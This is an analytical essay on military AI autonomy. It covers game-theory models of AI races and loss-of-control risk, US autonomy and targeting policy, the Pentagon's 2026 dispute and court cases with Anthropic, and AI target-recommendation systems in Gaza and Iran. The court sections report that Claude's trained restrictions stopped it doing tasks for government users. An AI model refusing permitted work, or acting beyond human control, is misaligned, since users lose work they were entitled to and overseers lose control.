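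Game theorists call the case with v₁ above c a prisoner's dilemma. The case with two stable outcomes is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who call the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma have usually picked the wrong game. In its model, whoever builds superintelligence either wins W or causes a disaster in which everyone loses D, and the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also identifies a problem of trust. It argues that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race, such as a decisive military advantage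 for the winner, also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

This is more reassuring about superintelligence than about most military AI. A drone that picks its own targets may kill the wrong people, but it is very unlikely to end civilization, so c is limited and an army may reasonably think v₁ exceeds it. For software that filters junk traffic, c is tiny. For nuclear launch, c is probably higher than v₂. The same two states could therefore be in a different game for each use of AI, and an agreement that works for one use may fail for another.

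### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a game to model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Enmity between teams varies by scenario, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

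If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the formula is:

Chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (number of teams × enmity)

Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and the chance of disaster is zero if μ is larger than the number it is divided by. With μ = 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams with full enmity and 80 percent for five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, their chance of disaster falls to zero.

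In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent if the same two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can then take only the precautions its lead allows, since a close rival could overtake it by skipping them. When the teams are nearly level, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

Secrecy makes promises harder to believe, even though the earlier result might make it look like a good thing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to sustain a slower pace. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. It may be dangerous for a state to know that its rival is only a month behind, but helpful for it to know that the rival is keeping its word. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival is keeping its word would probably also learn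 a good deal about how far behind it is.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, and a careless team could be building a tool just as well as an agent. Their result is about safety, which overlaps with controllability, and not directly about whether AI acts by itself. The model also caps enmity at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it leaves out teams hostile enough to prefer the disaster.

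*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from a disaster as a separate variable, which can be larger than the value of winning. In its game, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The result depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the contest, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome when a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, both states pause. Between those two values, either outcome is stable, as in the two-state game with v₁ below c.

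They also found a case that the two-state game leaves out because its states are identical. The leading state may prefer to pause while the trailing state prefers to race, because the leader's pause is a chance to catch up. A leading state that keeps its AI a tool may therefore get no restraint in return, even from a rival that understands the danger equally well.

### Must states compete?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states must adopt AI-enabled weapons and bring AI into military command to remain strong. In their view, an army without AI would be outmatched, and a government that removed it would put the nation at risk. They expected people to lose control through small decisions that each save time or money, much as the LessWrong commenter feared.

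Hendrycks and colleagues thought officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, and compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the two-state game, such officials have a very large v₂. If v₂ were 100 and the other numbers stayed as in the table, a chance of just over 2 percent that the rival would go autonomous would justify doing the same. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to stay near that figure.

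"Superintelligence Strategy" nevertheless opposes an all-out race. It argues that a state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and recommends that states maintain it deliberately. The standoff gives a state a way to respond to e, which the two-state game does not, because the state can disable a rival's project that endangers everyone.

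Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the speed of battle could reduce the human in the loop to someone who clicks "accept, accept, accept". They propose requiring human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, which they think may matter more than approval of every minor engagement. Under this policy, AI systems would be supervised agents rather than tools, with much less supervision of minor engagements than of severe attacks.

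*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing by starting from the racers' own assumptions and changing the payoffs. At first, two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state should race. The paper then lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risks of losing control, misuse and nuclear war, and leaves less time for safety research. That change alone doesn't alter either state's best choice, because racing still yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races.

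Their key change is to cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt that the winner would dominate the loser, since rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centers or stay close enough behind to defend themselves. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not, so mutual restraint can last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) supports them on this point, reporting that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Such a short lead matters little in a competition that lasts decades, though it may matter a great deal in a six-week war.

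Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. They thought in 2025 that no real race was under way. But they took no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, which is the case that worries security officials. They also define AGI as highly capable agents, so a state could follow their advice completely and still deploy narrower agents throughout its army.

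In January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always do what its makers intend, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In the game's terms, he put v₂ above c. The US Navy's strategy makes the same trade-off under a "Wartime Approach", which assesses risks as if the country were already at war, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A navy that does this uses its wartime v₂ in peacetime. It also gives rivals a reason to raise their p, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would predict.

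For superintelligence, the case against racing seems stronger, because an uncontrolled system would harm its owner as much as anyone, which makes c enormous. For ordinary weapons and cyber defense, Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that most states under threat will not choose to go without. Their argument supports controllable agents at least as strongly as uncontrollable ones.

### Bureaucracies, alliances and honest mistakes

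These models treat a state as one player with one set of payoffs, but in a real government the people who gain from autonomy often don't bear the consequences of accidents. An air force with faster drones gains v₁, while the foreign ministry has to answer for a drone that bombs a wedding. If the air force makes the decision, it may act as though c were close to zero. Conversely, a legal department that would be blamed for an accident may block a system the country needs. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model and add elections, which can make a short-term gain worth more to a ruling party than the country's long-term interest.

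Alliances also change the numbers. A small state under the protection of a large one may have a low v₂, because its ally's agents would defend it, so it can keep its own AI a tool. But the ally may complain that the small state slows their shared air defenses by waiting for human approval. An alliance also gives a rival several countries to watch, and the rival may respond to the least restrained of them.

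The models also generally assume that states know what they are choosing between. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the first-mover advantage, but those perceptions can be wrong. Secrecy makes it hard to estimate p, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy.

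A state can be just as wrong about its own c. Serious accidents are rare until an agent is in wide use, so a few years of trials without one may only reflect how small the trials were. Suppose the true c is 5 but officials, reassured by the trials and the supplier, estimate it at 3. With v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 6, they will use a threshold of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.75. If they estimate p at 0.5, they will deploy agents, believing this is the safer choice. Their average score will be −4.5, compared with −3.5 if they had kept to tools.

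## United States: military autonomy policy and the dispute with Anthropic

US military policy does not require AI to remain a tool. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has had a written procedure since 2012 for approving weapons that choose their own targets. In its newer policies, most of them from 2026, it aims to adopt AI faster and give commanders firmer control of it. In February 2026 this approach led to an open conflict with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

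### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

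Suppose the navy buys an armed robot boat. Under the directive, it is semi-autonomous if operators can only send it against a particular enemy flotilla, even if it steers itself and times its own shots. A physically identical boat would be autonomous if operators could also tell it to attack any vessel of a certain model, because a type of target is too broad to count as an operator's selection.

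Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides where the boat goes, how long it operates and what kind of vessel it attacks may be exercising enough judgment, even though nobody sees the target before the boat fires. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. Some flexibility may be justified, since a crew shooting down missiles can't deliberate the way a staff planning an air raid can. But the wording lets officials lower the required level of judgment without changing the directive.

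Most of the other requirements concern controllability and transparency. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. A fully autonomous weapon can meet all these requirements.

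An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they examine tests under realistic conditions, operator training, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

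The rule explains how to get approval for autonomous weapons, so it works more like a licensing system than a ban. If the officials refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

### Exceptions and waivers

Several kinds of autonomous weapon don't need the senior review. The most important are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against attacks that are too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. They may fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, but not at people. The exemption relies on the same argument about speed that Gwern made about tools in general, and the Pentagon accepted it for missile defense long before language models existed.

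Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so the army wouldn't need an under secretary's approval under it to run the hunter on its own network or send it into an enemy's. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, probably including much of the software that recommends targets to a headquarters.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The rules on testing, human judgment and the law of war would still apply, but the officials who normally check compliance would not have done so. One person can therefore remove the main safeguard when the pressure to deploy is greatest. The department can even rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is department policy and not a statute.

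### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop.

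The chapter also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". In the two-state game, faster combat raises v₂, the loss from being left behind, and adversaries' advances raise p, the chance that they will go autonomous.

The same document warns of automation bias. The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", partly because AI can process intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. That scale and speed also make oversight difficult. An officer who receives 200 recommended targets, each based on thousands of images and intercepted messages, cannot repeat the analysis, whether the software is a tool that stops at the recommendation or an agent that acts on it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with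 AI but does not supply them.

Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far of the Pentagon's focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The quoted passages support only the weaker claim that full autonomy "may" become necessary, and a chapter about the future does not authorize any weapon. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. Still, officers use doctrine to plan training and purchases, so predicting full autonomy there can help bring it about.

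When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The first claim depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. The second describes current practice, which the official did not promise to continue. That claim presumably refers to newer AI software, since US warships have for decades carried guns that can shoot down missiles automatically.

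The Pentagon also announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management on the day of Bloomberg's report. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as a network of AI agents that would keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision. Agents could still collect images, query databases and prepare options on their own initiative while an officer decided whether to strike. The Pentagon's promise of a human in the loop concerns that final decision and leaves plenty of room for agents in the earlier steps.

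### Control in the June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. It orders defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is close to the ordinary meaning and doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand. A person who monitors and corrects is on the loop at most. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". AI agents pursue objectives, so this definition fits the hunter much better than the alert list.

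Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. An army can't rely on a system that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a supplier may also be the first to notice a dangerous fault, and under the memorandum it couldn't fix the fault or stop the system without approval from the government, which has the strongest reason to keep the system running.

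Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, gave a fairly favorable assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He saw the memorandum as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards, under which agencies would test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. But he thought it failed to settle who should decide what the military may do with AI, and he wanted Congress to set the limits. The privacy organization EPIC was harsher, dismissing the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

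The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The update was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not mention the senior review or "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the secretary was free to keep, weaken or strengthen both.

Three changes would matter most in any new version of the directive. If the exceptions grew to include attacks on people or offensive use of supervised weapons, many more weapons would skip the senior review. If a single official could approve a weapon, the review would be easier to pass. If the directive covered cyber operations, it would restrict agents that the 2023 version does not. The annual reviews could loosen or tighten the directive, since officials would revisit it after every accident as well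 as every advance by a rival.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in the peacetime US military. The command is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technological change, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

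In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a November 30 memo that set October 1, 2027, as the date for an initial operating capability. The Pentagon was to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this type needs authorization by law, but the officials in charge wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress did not act.

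The project is named after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in armor. The idea is that cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons. The command's mission statement promises "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which need not be autonomous. A drone that a soldier flies by remote control is unmanned without being an AI agent, and the command could begin by buying mostly drones of this kind. But 50,000 drones in the air would need 50,000 pilots if each pilot flew one, so a force built around large numbers of cheap drones will want ones that need less human attention.

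The command may also change the argument inside the Pentagon. Its commander's budget and reputation will depend on autonomous warfare, so a powerful officer will be arguing for v₁, the advantage from agents. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, one of the reviewers under the 2023 directive, also has four stars but has many other duties.

### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial policy and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance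 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an analyst who asked Claude about one suspect might end up with information about many more Americans than intended.

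Anthropic was not asking the Pentagon to keep Claude a tool, and a Claude agent that broke into a foreign network could have complied with the policy. On weapons, the company wanted a human to make the final decision to use force, a human in the loop for one kind of action. Amodei also tied this limit to what "today's technology" could do, so it was interim, like the Tool AI future that Foresight's experts preferred.

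On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's position to all contracts for AI services by ordering that each one allow "any lawful use". That wording did not rule out autonomous weapons, because no US law bans them and Directive 3000.09 provides a way to approve them. Anthropic's contract was stricter than the government's own rules, while the Pentagon's wording would have made Claude available for any autonomous weapon that passed the senior review or received a waiver.

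On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said none of his many other vendors had raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

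Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

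### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to pause one of them while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". War had therefore affected the legal position before any court had fully decided whether the designation was lawful.

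In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the law it relied on. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the court found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

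On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

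The two courts applied different laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the appeals case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The appeals court's majority decided that a company can manipulate a product without bad intentions, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks is one way to do so. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered the company's actions rather than its motives.

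The evidence that Claude would fail in battle was thin. The refusals that the government's briefs cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation abroad began with an executive's remark to another vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and on possible updates.

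That worry is more reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but a test can easily miss a refusal that only happens in rare situations. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant the law to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally treated as a national security threat.

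Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In its petition, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026) agreed in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the court had relied on a dictionary when the congressional record supported a different reading.

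Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on November 18 the administration urged the full court to reject the rehearing request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. That argument is hard to reconcile with the ruling's reach. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts unless a later decision overturns it.

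### Who should set the limit?

The government can make a good argument without calling Anthropic a saboteur. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, may create an operational risk even if it means no harm.

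As an example of the problem, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Officers defending a base against a swarm of drones would have no time for that call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, but even granting exceptions this way could be unworkable in an emergency. An army that used models from five companies might also have to keep track of five sets of limits.

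Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. A company that makes helicopter engines can say that an engine is unsafe above a certain altitude without claiming control over military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the department could have bought a model without these limits elsewhere. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from every business that works with the military. The engine comparison is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly to gaps in the law, because elected politicians have a much better claim than a company to decide how to fill those gaps.

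The judges' questions in May support both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried about the model being unpredictable and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If they are right, the Pentagon has a reason not to trust Claude to fire when ordered, and just as good a reason not to let Claude, or a rival's equally opaque model, choose targets alone.

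The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy a model with conditions attached, and the California ruling leaves it free to do so. The need for reliable weapons helps justify that refusal, but it is a much weaker reason for punishing the supplier.

### Agents that answer to commanders

The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse an order, which is a problem of controllability. Anthropic was worried about autonomy combined with poor reliability, because Claude could attack the wrong people with no human there to stop it. An obedient agent would solve the Pentagon's problem, but much of Anthropic's would remain.

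This fits the policies of 2026 as a whole. The Pentagon wants AI that its commanders can direct, correct and stop, and that nobody outside the chain of command can interfere with. A highly autonomous weapon could meet those requirements. A tools-only policy would instead restrict the commanders themselves, by forbidding them to delegate an attack to software even if they could fully control it. Directive 3000.09, the targeting doctrine and NSPM-11 contain no such restriction.

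The appeals ruling also makes it riskier for suppliers to build limits into their models, because the court accepted that the training developers use to make models safer for everyone can be a national security risk. If Microsoft trained a model on its draft rule against offensive cyber operations and the Pentagon considered such operations essential, the majority's reasoning could apply to Microsoft too. It could also apply to a supplier that used a guardrail like Bengio's and set a threshold the army couldn't change.

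Competition weakens a supplier's ability to limit how its AI is used, even where the law permits such limits. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the company's main rival, OpenAI, announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California court describes. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, which makes it harder for any one company to insist on limits.

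Suppliers would have more power if they refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity and could not commit their employers. Even a joint refusal might not be enough, because NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt open-source models or develop their own. A company keeps some influence if its model is clearly better, as the government's quick return to Anthropic for Mythos suggests. It loses that influence when rivals catch up, which in AI often takes only months.

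An act of Congress would be much harder to get around. It could require human approval before any lethal attack, which would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, so no company could gain an advantage by being less scrupulous. The deputy secretary of defense could not waive the requirement unless the law allowed it. But the law would cover only the decision to kill, and the Pentagon could still use agents to find targets and defend networks.

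## Gaza and Iran: AI that recommends targets

A law requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would probably have changed little in Gaza or Iran. Israel and the United States used software to recommend targets in these wars, but by most accounts people approved the strikes. Software that sorts information and recommends options for a person to choose from is called a decision-support system, and it is tool AI by definition. The two wars are therefore a good test of how much human control a tools-only policy preserves when an army wants to hit hundreds of targets a day.

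### From sensor data to a strike

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an operator uses it. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024, US Central Command (Centcom) fed it 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

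Buildings and bases usually enter the process earlier. Before a war, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the next steps. Specialists match targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to units. Maven speeds up several of these steps, including for targets whose records are out of date.

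Maven only narrowly passes the display-or-execute test for a tool, because ordering a strike takes a few clicks. A ship's crew or a pilot still has to launch the weapon, whereas the electricity company's approval blocker cuts the connection itself.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarizes how it reportedly worked. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photos, phone data, social media connections and patterns of communication. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they matched those characteristics. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination.

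+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the list included as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings. It produced targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report that The Conversation quotes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software could produce 100 in a day.

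The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to an extract in Longreads (2024). This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defense worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's. Lavender's training data reportedly included some civil defense workers.

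The Israeli military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it attacks only military targets and does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. The officers are anonymous, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people, and no public evidence shows which is right.

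If the officers' account is true, the army is more to blame than the software. They said the army had decided that killing 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior operative, and that it often used unguided bombs on people in their homes. People made those decisions, and a perfectly accurate list would not have changed them. Lavender supplied enough names for the army to apply the policy tens of thousands of times.

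### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

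The Pentagon has publicly credited AI with much of this. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress says Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". It also says the time needed to synchronize targeting in Centcom's region fell "from weeks to hours", so the two figures presumably refer to different steps. None of these numbers measures how long anyone spent checking a target.

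Targeting with Maven also takes fewer people. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An army could use the people it saves to check targets more carefully, or just employ fewer people.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, The Washington Post reported that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on that helped operators work with Maven's other parts and didn't recommend targets itself. Both accounts could be roughly right if other parts of Maven found the targets and Claude let officers sort and question the results in ordinary language. An unnamed official quoted by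 CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision, but this is an insider's estimate, not a published test result.

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. If so, this use of Claude was compatible with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

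### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on unnamed officials involved in the investigation.

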